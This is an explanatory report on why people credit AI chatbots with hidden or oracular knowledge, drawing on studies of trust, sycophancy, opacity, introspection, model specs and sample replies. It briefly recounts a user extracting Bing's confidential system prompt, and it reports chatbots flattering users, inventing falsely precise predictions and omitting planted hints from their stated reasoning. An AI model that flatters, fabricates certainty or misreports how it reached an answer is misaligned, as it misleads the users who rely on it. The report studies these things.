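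This is one of the few studies that measured something very close to belief in hidden knowledge, because the predictions were fictitious and the AI had no real insight. It doesn't show that believing in astrology makes people trust AI, because some people may just be more willing to believe any prediction about themselves. Participants who believed in astrology also gave more credit to the personality test. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were less likely to believe the AI.

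*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two surveys of 695 Americans. People who called themselves more religious, or who prayed and attended services more often, also asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This may be surprising, since religious leaders have warned against treating a machine as an authority. Pope Leo XIV, for example, has cautioned people against relying on AI as an oracle.

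The main explanation seems to be that religious people ask for moral advice more often in general. Zheng and colleagues measured how often participants consulted 13 other sources that had nothing to do with AI or religion, and this accounted for most of the link. A smaller part was explained by the belief that chatbots are trusted moral authorities, and only that part concerns how people see the AI. Someone who regularly asks friends and family what is right may also ask a chatbot without thinking it has special access to the truth.

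Zheng and colleagues list reasons why an AI might seem godlike to a believer. It appears to know nearly everything, has no body and is always available, and people usually talk to it in private. Religious people may also be quicker to see minds in things that aren't human. These are hypotheses about how the link could arise. The surveys measured everything at one time, so they can't establish which attitude came first. They also covered moral advice, which doesn't have to involve hidden facts.

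### Does mystery create authority?

Keane and Tewari argue in their Fortune article that people see AI as an authority partly because nobody, including its designers, can fully explain how it reaches an answer. They see the same kind of mystery in older oracles that rely on chance, such as the Hindu Ram Shalaka, in which the user touches a random square in a grid and a fixed counting procedure leads to a verse of scripture.

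In an interview with the University of Michigan, Keane suggested that people can discount a friend's advice because they know the friend's history and biases. They can't see whose opinions went into an algorithm, so its advice seems to come from nowhere. Keane also pointed out that a search engine shows many sources, which suggests that there may be more than one answer, while a chatbot tends to give a single answer without showing where it came from. That contrast is weaker now because many chatbots search the web and link to their sources.

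The anthropologist Dan Sperber described a related effect, for speech that is hard to understand, in *The Guru Effect* (2010). When people respect a speaker, they assume that an obscure remark must be worth interpreting. If they can't work it out, they may conclude that it is too deep for them and respect the speaker even more. This could explain the appeal of some mystical replies from chatbots, but not of a sentence like "he still loves you", which the user understands without knowing what the claim is based on.

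Sperber's account depends on the speaker already having some authority, and a large study supports that part of it. Guan describes how Hoogeveen and colleagues showed more than 10,000 people in 24 countries obscure New-Age statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. In a sample of 301 of these people, the scientist's statements had an average credibility of 4.34 out of 7 and the guru's had 3.69. The statements were equally obscure in both cases, so the difference came from the speaker. But the study didn't include clear statements for comparison, so it can't show that obscurity itself made anything more credible.

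Another experiment that Guan describes counts against the idea that mystery adds credibility. Davoodi and Lombrozo asked people about scientific and religious beliefs that they held without knowing the mechanism involved. People then imagined a trusted expert who shared the belief telling them that the mechanism was unknown, or that it was a mystery. Confidence fell by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale for religious beliefs and by 1.0 to 1.1 points for scientific ones, so people seem to tolerate mystery better in religion. An oracle that never mentions its methods might still be more convincing than an expert who admits ignorance, because users can imagine a good explanation.

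Many opaque systems inspire no reverence. In 2020, students in England protested against an algorithm that had helped set their exam grades, and the government dropped it within days. Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge (2021) found that people were reluctant to use medical AI partly because they saw it as a black box. People thought they understood how a doctor reaches a decision, although they mostly didn't. When the researchers briefly explained how the algorithm worked, people became more willing to use it.

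The exam algorithm and the fortune-telling chatbot differ in ways that probably matter. The students hadn't asked for the algorithm's judgment, many of them disliked it, and they could compare it with their teachers' grades. Someone who asks a chatbot about a former partner has chosen to ask, may like the answer and has nothing to check it against. Opacity may therefore increase trust mainly by removing a reason for doubt, and it is unlikely to create trust in a system that people already dislike.

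Studies of doctors suggest that opacity isn't the main source of chatbots' authority, because showing people the evidence behind an answer doesn't reliably make them more critical. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

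Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when an AI cites its sources. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them the AI's answers with extracts from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answers. With the AI's help, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

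The physicians were more likely to follow the AI's advice when they thought at least one source supported it, even if the advice was wrong. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. When the AI was right and the physician was wrong, the physician accepted its advice in 77 percent of cases with apparent support and 34 percent without.

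There were few wrong answers, and a physician who was already inclined to change their mind may have read the sources more generously. Doctors also learn to ask for evidence, while a person who wants a message from a spirit may not care where it comes from. Still, the study makes it hard to treat opacity as a general explanation. People can believe a machine because they can't see its reasons, but also because it showed them reasons that look good.

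### What the chatbot adds

The explanations so far mostly concern the user, but the way a chatbot answers also matters. Flattery is a plausible cause, since a user who hears that their suspicion was brilliant has less reason to question it. Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery leads to more oracle use by re-analysing a three-week trial that some of them had helped run. The trial's researchers had randomly assigned 1,015 people in the United States to a chatbot that flattered them, one that challenged them or one that did neither. The participants talked to their chatbot regularly and sent more than 95,000 messages in total.

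Oracle use was 5.4 percent with the flattering chatbot, 5.5 percent with the challenging one and 4.4 percent with the balanced one. Because people were randomly assigned, the chatbots probably caused the difference, but it is only about one message in a hundred. It is also not evidence that flattery plays a special role, because the chatbot that contradicted people had the same effect.

The flattering and challenging chatbots also both gave more *oracular responses* than the balanced one, meaning replies that give the user an interpretation, decision or script instead of material for their own judgment. "You were right to leave him" and "you were wrong to leave him" are both verdicts. Cheng and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which users who keep receiving verdicts come to expect them and ask for more, but the trial only partly supports this. If receiving verdicts gradually led people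 to ask for them, oracle use should have grown faster with those two chatbots than with the balanced one, and the researchers found no such difference.

There were hints that people increasingly asked the flattering chatbot to interpret them and other people, and the challenging chatbot to judge whether something was right. This would make sense if people ask a chatbot for whatever it seems good at providing. Flattery may also affect what people believe more than how they phrase their questions, but the re-analysis didn't measure belief.

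A friendly tone can have a similar effect on factual questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions with help from either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot gave each participant three right and three wrong answers, and participants could look anything up online. One question was which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot told some participants Venezuela. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

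Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on how much they had trusted chatbots beforehand. Some checked everything, while others never checked, even for the answer about Colombia, which anyone could have looked up in a minute.

False precision is another reason people believe an AI knows hidden things. A statement that someone will call "on Thursday evening" sounds informed because a person who was guessing would usually be vaguer. That inference is often fair when a person is speaking, but a language model can produce a date or a percentage as easily as a vague phrase, so the detail isn't evidence that it has any information. The citations that misled the physicians had a similar effect, although those sources were real and could have been relevant. Researchers have studied how chatbots express confidence and uncertainty more directly than they have studied this kind of invented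 detail.

Chatbots can also introduce mystical language themselves. According to a note published with Keane and Tewari's article, Anthropic saw Claude 4 drift into mystical themes without prompting, which its engineers had neither trained for nor predicted. Anthropic saw this most clearly when two copies of the model talked to each other without a human, so the finding doesn't show how often users encounter it. But a user who receives a mystical reply may not have asked for one, and the surprise might make the message seem more genuine.

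Perhaps more often, the model follows the user's lead. Guan gave six language models the same credibility tests that Hoogeveen's and Davoodi's teams had given people. When the models answered as themselves, their ratings of confidence in religious beliefs were low, between 2.1 and 3.4 out of 7. When Guan instructed them to answer as particular survey participants, the ratings rose to between 5.1 and 5.5, close to the human average. In these role-played answers, an expert's remark that something was "a mystery" barely changed the confidence ratings for a religious belief, although it had lowered people's ratings by 0.6 points.

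The models gave ratings on a scale and may behave differently in a long conversation. None was newer than Qwen3.5, and several were much older. But the results suggest that a chatbot in the role of a believer may show less concern about a missing explanation than a real believer does. Someone who asks a chatbot to speak as a spiritual guide could then lose a doubt they would have kept if they had thought about the question alone.

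## What does a model know that its user does not?

Users are sometimes right to think a chatbot knows something they don't, though a confident tone or an invented percentage can make it seem better informed than it is. A current model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and AI models now prove theorems that nobody had proved before. A correction that denied a model knows anything its user doesn't would also mislead the user.

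Most of what a model knows and its user doesn't is also available in libraries or on websites, so it isn't hidden knowledge. The woman who asked about her former partner could learn a lot from a chatbot about breakups in general, but she wanted a fact about one man, which neither a chatbot nor a library has.

### Obscure facts

A chatbot can seem to have secret sources when it has only trained on a page that the user never saw. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer, Oasis, is on Wikipedia, but a user who had never heard of the club might still be impressed.

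Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appeared and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, both from 2025, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Wikipedia is a favourable test, because developers very probably train on it. A model may have stored nothing about a village football club whose records exist only on paper.

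A model can also store a fact and fail to produce it. Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact, with different wording and in both directions (where Oasis first played, and who first played at the Boardwalk), and a model had to get all four right. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 answered without working through intermediate steps, they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts. Across the models, working through intermediate steps recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that a model had stored but could not produce directly. Rare facts were the hardest to recall, although the best models had stored almost as many rare facts as popular ones.

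*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, calls this gap "hidden knowledge", but in a much narrower sense than users who treat an AI as an oracle have in mind. In the paper's sense, a model has hidden knowledge if its internal calculations separate right answers from wrong ones better than its visible output does. The facts tested were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and all came from a public database.

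The researchers had three models produce 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions. They then paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and calculated *K*, the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. One score was how likely the model was to write the answer. Another came from asking the model whether the answer was true. For the internal score, they trained a simple classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

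One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model was by far the most likely to write "BMW", and scoring the answers by likelihood put the correct one ahead in only three pairs, so *K* was 3/8. The classifier scored both correct answers above all the incorrect ones, so *K* was 1.

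On average, the internal score showed 40 percent more knowledge than the best external one, though the gap ranged from 14 to 57 percent across the three models. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. All three models were small. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out some facts that seem accessible only through a model's internal states.

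A user who suspects a chatbot knows more than it has told them can therefore be right. Rewording the question may produce a fact the chatbot had just said it didn't know. It may also produce a made-up answer, and the user would have to look it up to tell which they got.

### Things the user never mentioned

A model can infer facts about a person from what they write and how they write it, which may feel like mind-reading. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments by real Reddit users and had them guess the writers' location, income, sex and other traits. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. In one of the paper's examples, a writer complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre that drivers associate with Melbourne. Spelling and style also give clues. For example, someone who writes "colour"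 is probably not American.

These inferences are mostly about the person typing. The woman's messages may reveal her age, her country and how much she misses her former partner. They contain much less about him, and only what she chose to include.

The detail may also have come from an earlier chat, since some chatbots save notes between conversations. A user may have forgotten mentioning a sister's name three months ago. A user startled by a correct detail can look through the saved notes, then ask again with the memory feature switched off.

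The system prompt is a simpler case of information that the model has and the user doesn't. In February 2023, the student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions, which included the internal name Sydney and a rule against disclosing it. Microsoft confirmed that the instructions were real. A user who thinks a chatbot is withholding something may be right, although these instructions usually concern tone, tools and topics to avoid. Some companies publish them, as Anthropic does for its Claude apps.

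### New discoveries

A chatbot can no longer safely tell users that it has never discovered anything important, though until recently it could almost always have said so truthfully. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that AI agents are solving several Erdős problems a month. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed these problems, and some had been open for decades. Claude also improved a longstanding lower bound on the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers.

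A bound like this counts as a result only if there is a proof. Before Claude found the proof, no book or person could have supplied it, so for a short time it met this report's definition of hidden knowledge. But Claude derived it from mathematics that people already knew, and any specialist can check each step. As Anthropic points out, most AI discoveries so far have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

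Some users are harder to correct because AI has helped make real discoveries. In Moore and colleagues' study, some people had developed pseudoscientific theories with a chatbot, but it would be false to tell them that an AI can't help discover anything new.

### Forecasts

Models can also forecast public events fairly well. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. It grades forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would score 0.25.

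In October 2025, the institute reported an average of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Both averages adjust for question difficulty. For comparison, a well-calibrated forecaster who gave every prediction a 90 percent chance would average 0.09. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around late 2026, with a wide margin of error. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 2025 score probably understates what current models can do.

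This ability depends on public information. A forecast about an election can draw on polls, news and earlier elections. The commenter whom DeepSeek promised a job offer by 7 April may have given it little more than a birth date and a description of what they hoped for. If they had included details of the application, a model could have estimated a rough chance of success, but the exact date would still have been false precision.

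Forecasting skill doesn't help with pure chance. A model can calculate that a ticket in the UK's Lotto has a 1 in 45,057,474 chance of winning the jackpot, but nothing in its training text can improve the odds for the next draw. It also can't predict the next tarot card from a shuffled deck, though it can interpret the card after someone draws it.

### What a model can't know

A model can only use information from its training, the current conversation or a connected tool, and what it can work out from them. If nobody recorded what two people said on a walk in 1962, a model cannot recover the conversation, though it can invent a convincing version. For the same reason, it cannot know a particular person's private thoughts. The chatbot could give the woman several explanations for her former partner's silence and say which is most common, as a sensible friend could.

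A model's access to information can differ between products, so "I can't know that" may be true in one app and false in another that runs on the same model. DeepSeek couldn't check whether the driver had a traffic ticket, but an AI agent connected to his email might find the notice. A model also has no information about events after its training text ends unless it can search the web or someone provides it. Without search, it may describe last year's government as the current one.

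People also wonder whether a chatbot knows what other users have told it. In an ordinary chat, the model receives only that user's conversation, though some workplace products share files or notes between colleagues. Companies' policies differ, but they may also train later models on users' chats, so a model could in principle repeat something a stranger once typed. This would be very hard for a user to prove, as a dispute in autumn 2026 shows.

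### The dispute over Claude's enzyme discovery

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and flagged an enzyme whose gene sits beside a series of repeated sequences in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the new system does.

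Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), Mestre first found them in unusually large viruses in 2022, and the team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". The team hadn't published the work, but it regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

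Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. *Anthropic's ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Mestre called the two findings essentially the same but did not allege deliberate copying. Mestre thought it more likely that people had guided Claude's search more than Anthropic suggested.

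The resemblance between the findings can't establish whether Claude copied the Copenhagen team, because two groups that search the DNA of similar viruses may well notice the same repeats. The bioengineer Seth Shipman said that many researchers already knew about these systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. If Claude had reproduced a mistake that existed only in the Copenhagen team's drafts, that would have been much stronger evidence of copying.

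To confirm Anthropic's denial independently, an outsider would need to see its training data, its records of who opened which chats, and the full instructions to the agents. Only Anthropic has all of these, and it is a party to the dispute. Its published account leaves some room for Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. According to the technical report, the first phase ran without human intervention, but in the second phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. None of this is evidence that the denial is false.

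Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) describes a similar case in mathematics. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether his extensive work with OpenAI's Codex, done with Levent Alpöge, could have contributed. OpenAI investigated and rejected the idea, but again the company was examining its own records.

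A chatbot can accurately tell a user that it can't look up other people's conversations. But if the user asks whether its training included such conversations, it can only repeat what its developer has said, because a model has no reliable record of its own training. Asking Claude whether it remembered Mestre's drafts would not have helped for the same reason.

### Can a model report on itself?

Users sometimes ask a chatbot how it knows something. The answer is informative only if the model can *introspect*, that is, observe its own internal states. Otherwise, it may produce a plausible explanation based on what people have written about AI.

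Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can detect changes to their own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces inside a model, added that pattern during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Models sometimes detected the addition and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but even with the most favourable settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20 percent of the time.

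*A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* also found that a model's reports can depend on its internal states. When the experiments changed the model's internal activity but not the visible text, the model's reports changed too, so the difference can't have come from the text alone.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) are more sceptical. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, they re-examined a test in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal states. Classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels equally well, so a model could have passed the test without introspecting. They also found that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to the input. A model that notices an added concept may be detecting only that something is odd. These findings are compatible with Lindsey's, since a report can depend on an internal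 state and still be a poor guide to it.

Other results are also mixed, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it had information an outside observer lacked. In another, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, but each model's judgments matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

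Models are often wrong about why they gave an answer. When researchers planted hints in a prompt, models that used the hints usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. People do something similar. In a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right, then said they chose it for its quality. If the woman asked why the chatbot said her former partner fears rejection, it might also give reasons that had nothing to do with how it reached that answer.

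Even with perfect introspection, a model would not learn how its developers trained it or which tools a product gives it. Much of the training text about AI describes older models, so a chatbot may claim a limit that only its predecessors had, such as being unable to search the web, when its search tool is on. It can also overstate its abilities by promising to keep working on a problem overnight in an app that does nothing between messages.

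A model's "I don't know" can be unreliable too. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts and gave it real and invented historical events. The model's *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, clearly distinguished fact from fiction. It was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, and 4.24 times as high when a real event had a fictional detail, such as the poet Su Shi passing an imperial examination and presenting the art of flying.

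Its writing did not reflect this. It expressed ignorance in 8.3 percent of its answers to familiar kinds of question but in only 3.5 percent of its answers to unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues consider this difference suggestive rather than firm, and trace it to the style of the old texts, in which an official might write "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. None of eight small models in three languages learned to express doubt when it should have. Today's chatbots get further training that can teach them to do so, but an expression of doubt alone doesn't prove that a model has checked what it knows.

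### Why a blanket denial is often false

A chatbot can know things that its user doesn't and couldn't easily find out. The user may be unable to see the system prompt, might never come across an obscure fact, and couldn't look up a theorem that no one had yet proved. So a chatbot may sound modest when it says, "I'm only a language model, so I can't know anything that you couldn't find out yourself," but it is often wrong. "I can't predict the future" is also too broad if the system forecasts elections better than most people do.

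A chatbot's blanket denial that it can infer anything about a user is easy to refute, although it is usually defended as simple and cautious. A user whose city the chatbot has just guessed correctly has good reason to doubt the denial, and may then doubt its other statements about its limits. An accurate denial is limited to a particular claim, such as one about what the former partner feels, and the reason the chatbot can't know it.

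| What the user believes about the AI | Is it true? | How the user could check |
|---|---|---|
| It knows obscure facts | True, though it also makes mistakes | Find an independent source |
| It knows facts that it hasn't managed to state | Partly true | Reword the question, then look up the answer |
| It can tell things about me that I never mentioned | Partly true | Look at saved notes, then ask again without them |
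| It has instructions that I can't see | Often true | See whether the company publishes them |
| It can discover something nobody knew | True in some fields, especially mathematics | Ask a specialist, or use proof-checking software |
| It can forecast public events | Partly true, as probabilities | Write down many forecasts and compare them with the results |
| It can predict a lottery draw or a shuffled card | False | Write down its predictions before the draw |
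| It knows what a particular person secretly thinks | False, though it can guess | Ask the person, who may not answer honestly |
| It knows about events that nobody recorded | False | Ask a witness, if there is one |
| It knows today's news | True only if it can search or someone supplies the news | Open the pages it links to |
| It can see other users' chats | False in an ordinary chat, but some products share information and some companies train on chats | Read the product's data policy, which outsiders can rarely verify |
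| It can explain how it works and what it can do | Partly true | Test the ability, or read the company's documentation |
| It passes on messages from a spirit or a god | Nothing supports this, and its training explains the text | No test could settle it, but asking again in a new chat may produce a different message |

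## What should a model say when a user credits it with secret insight?

AI companies publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, with rules on honesty, role play and users' choices. The rules are general, so applying them to a user who thinks a chatbot can see the future takes some interpretation.

### What the companies' rules ask for

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one value, honesty and transparency, covers being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed both would not let the woman in the opening example think it knew what her former partner was thinking, and it would leave her to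 decide whether to wait for him.

OpenAI's Model Spec now includes rules on how a model uses what it has stored about a person. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the model should separate what the user said from what it inferred, and should fully and correctly answer questions about how it used earlier chats. If a user is startled that the chatbot knows her sister's name, and the name came from a saved note, the chatbot should tell her so.

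The Spec also covers users who would rather have the model choose for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can mention that possibility and help the person reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as a decision they have already made. So even a model that could predict a user's choices very well would have to leave those choices to the user.

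Mowshowitz found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, so the detailed version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier is still a useful guide, though individual rules may have changed. Under that version, the model should be forthright about its knowledge, confidence and capabilities, especially where the truth might surprise a reasonable user. Withholding information counts as misleading if the information would materially change the user's understanding. If a user asks for role play, the model should comply without imposing an objective point of view. It may explain that a practice has no factual evidence behind it, but it shouldn't condemn the practice wholesale or try to persuade the user.

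In one example from the 2025 version that resembles oracle use, a user asks whether a relationship is over. OpenAI approves a reply in which the model suggests thinking back to when the user's feelings started to change, and rejects one in which it answers yes on the grounds that merely asking the question shows things are over.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August update to its guidance clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". For example, the question "You can see his messages, so what did he write?" falsely assumes that the model can see the messages.

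Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can override the 2025 honesty rule, but only with an explicit instruction. In OpenAI's example, a company tells its bot to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts an evasive "I'm not sure" as the right answer to a user who asks. A tarot company might argue that it can likewise forbid the model to discuss whether its readings are real. It might lose that argument, because OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit some intentional deception. But the people most likely to believe a reading may well be using an app like this, and they can't see its instructions.

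Anthropic says its constitution for Claude explains the values it wants Claude to have and why, and gives advice on difficult trade-offs such as balancing honesty with compassion. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The two approaches would probably lead to similar replies to a user who asks for lottery numbers. They might differ more when a grieving user asks for a message from her mother, since a rule to be forthright doesn't settle when or how gently to say something.

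Microsoft released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for comment in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code as meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and to guide the company's models from 2027. Control in this sense mostly means that people can direct a system and stop it. Someone who lets a chatbot decide whether they should marry could stop asking it at any time, so a model could meet a strict standard of human control and still encourage this kind of deference.

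These documents state aims that models don't always meet. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

### What a good reply contains

Suppose a job applicant writes, "You can see what's coming. Will I get the offer by Friday?" A good reply starts by addressing the specific ability the applicant credits the model with, which here is foresight about a single event. A general warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't address that belief, because people who believe in a fortune-teller often accept that she is sometimes wrong.

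The model should correct the false part of the belief and confirm the true part. It has no information about what the employer will decide, but it can give a rough idea of how long hiring usually takes. It should also tell the applicant which parts of its answer come from their own message and which come from general knowledge.

The chatbot should then help with whatever made the applicant ask, such as anxiety or a second offer that expires on Friday. Finally, it should suggest an independent check, such as asking the recruiter. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor check because its second answer draws on the same information as the first.

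All of this fits in a short paragraph:

> I have no information from inside the company, so I can't tell whether they'll choose you or when. You said the final interview was on Tuesday. Employers often take a week or more after that, so you couldn't conclude much from hearing nothing by Friday. You could ask the recruiter when they expect to decide. If you have another offer with a deadline, I can help you ask for more time once I know the date.

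The reply doesn't include "I'm only a language model" because that phrase would not tell the applicant why the model can't answer this question. Many replies need fewer parts than this one. If a user thanks the chatbot for "magically" finding a recipe, for example, the chatbot can just mention the website it used.

### Six cases

The replies in these cases are illustrations, and no study has tested their wording.

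A user writes, "You've analysed everything, so give me Saturday's winning lottery numbers." A weak reply gives six numbers and adds that they "feel strong this week". Another just says that an AI can't predict the future, which doesn't help. A better one would be:

> Nobody can know the numbers before the draw, and past draws don't help. Every combination has the same chance. Your choice only affects how many people you'd share a jackpot with. A lot of people play birthdays, so numbers above 31 are less popular.

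The user was right that the model has information about lotteries, and the advice about birthdays gives them the useful part of it. If they only want numbers, the lottery's own random pick is a better source than the model, because language models produce some "random" numbers far more often than others, and many users could end up with similar tickets. If the user mentions that the ticket money was meant for rent, the reply should address the rent first.

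The woman who asks what her former partner secretly thinks could get a weak reply even from a chatbot that admits its limits. "I can't read minds, but I'd say there's an 85 percent chance he misses you" takes back its own correction, because the percentage has no source. A better reply would be:

> I can't tell what he feels. You've told me that he looks at your posts and doesn't write. People do that because they miss someone, but also out of curiosity or habit, and any of those would fit what you've described. If you want to know whether he'd like to talk, you'd learn more by sending him a short message than by asking me. You could also decide now how long you'd wait if he never wrote.

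The suggestion to write to him would be bad advice if he had asked her to leave him alone, or if she had left because she was afraid of him. If her messages suggest either, the model should ask before it recommends any contact.

Another user writes, "You were trained on the suppressed files. What is the government hiding about the crash?" "I'm not allowed to discuss that" would be a poor answer because it implies that the model has something to hide. "There are no suppressed files" would also be poor, because the model can't know that. Governments do keep secrets, and the CIA's mind-control experiments became public only in 1975, after the agency had destroyed most of the records. A better reply would be:

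> Some records may well be closed, and I can't open them. My training text may include leaked documents posted online, though I can't list everything that was in it. I can go through the official crash report with you, note what it doesn't explain and help you write a freedom of information request.

The user may then ask whether the chatbot has instructions it won't show. If it does, it should say so and describe in general terms what they cover, if it can.

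The fourth user writes, "Mum died in March. Can you give me a message from her?" One weak reply begins "My darling, I forgive you", as if it came from the mother. Another says that the dead can't send messages, which is a cold answer and also takes a position on the afterlife that the model doesn't need to take. It only has to be honest about where its own words come from:

> I'm so sorry about your mum. I can't pass on a message from her. Anything I wrote would come from me and what you told me about her. If it would help, you could describe how she talked, and I could write something in her style. Or we could write down what you'd like to say to her.

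It makes sense to say this before writing any letter, because saying it afterwards could feel like taking the letter away. If the user still wants one, the model can write it and make clear that it is imagined. It should step out of the role if the user asks the imagined mother for facts, such as where she put a ring or whether she really forgave a brother. The mother's old letters and people who knew her are better sources for what she might have thought.

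"You know better than my doctor. Should I stop taking these tablets?" is harder, because the first sentence could be partly true. A model may know more of the research on a particular drug than a busy family doctor does. "I'm not a doctor, please see one" avoids the question, and the user has already seen one. Telling the user to stop or continue would be worse. A better reply would be:

> I may know more of the published research on this drug than your doctor has had time to read. But your doctor has examined you and seen your test results, and I haven't. I don't want you to stop because of what I say, since stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous. What makes you want to stop? If it's a side effect, a pharmacist may be able to tell you today whether the tablets could be causing it.

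This reply compares what the model and the doctor have each had access to, without ranking them as authorities. The model shouldn't side with doctors out of habit, because they do make mistakes. If the dose on the label is ten times the usual maximum, the model should say so clearly and tell the user to call a pharmacist or doctor before taking the next tablet. If the symptoms sound like an emergency, it should say so immediately.

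Suppose a user writes, "It's my birthday! Do me a dramatic tarot reading." A good reply gives the reading: "The Tower! Lightning, falling masonry, and somebody's plans for the evening in ruins. Check on the cake." A weaker reply opens with a paragraph about the lack of scientific evidence for tarot.

### Why the birthday reading needs no correction

The birthday user has asked for entertainment and hasn't said that the model knows anything. They probably already know its limits, so leaving them out doesn't mislead the user. OpenAI's 2025 rule on role play supports the same conclusion. The model can also explain what a card traditionally means without endorsing tarot, much as it can explain the plot of a novel without claiming the events happened.

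But the same user may start to take the reading seriously, and the model can judge this only from their messages. Some changes are fairly easy to notice.

| The user writes | What may have changed | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| "Ha! Draw me another one" | Nothing | Continue the reading |
| "Did you really shuffle the cards?" | They sincerely want to know how it works | Step out of the role and say whether the software drew cards at random or the model just wrote the name of one |
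| "How did you know about my sister?" | They may think it has hidden knowledge | Say where the detail came from, or that it was a lucky guess |
| "So I should turn down the job?" | The reading is now guiding a real decision | Say that the cards carry no information about the job, and offer to compare the options |
| "I can't decide anything until you read the cards" | They may depend on the readings | Stop the reading and ask what they have to decide |

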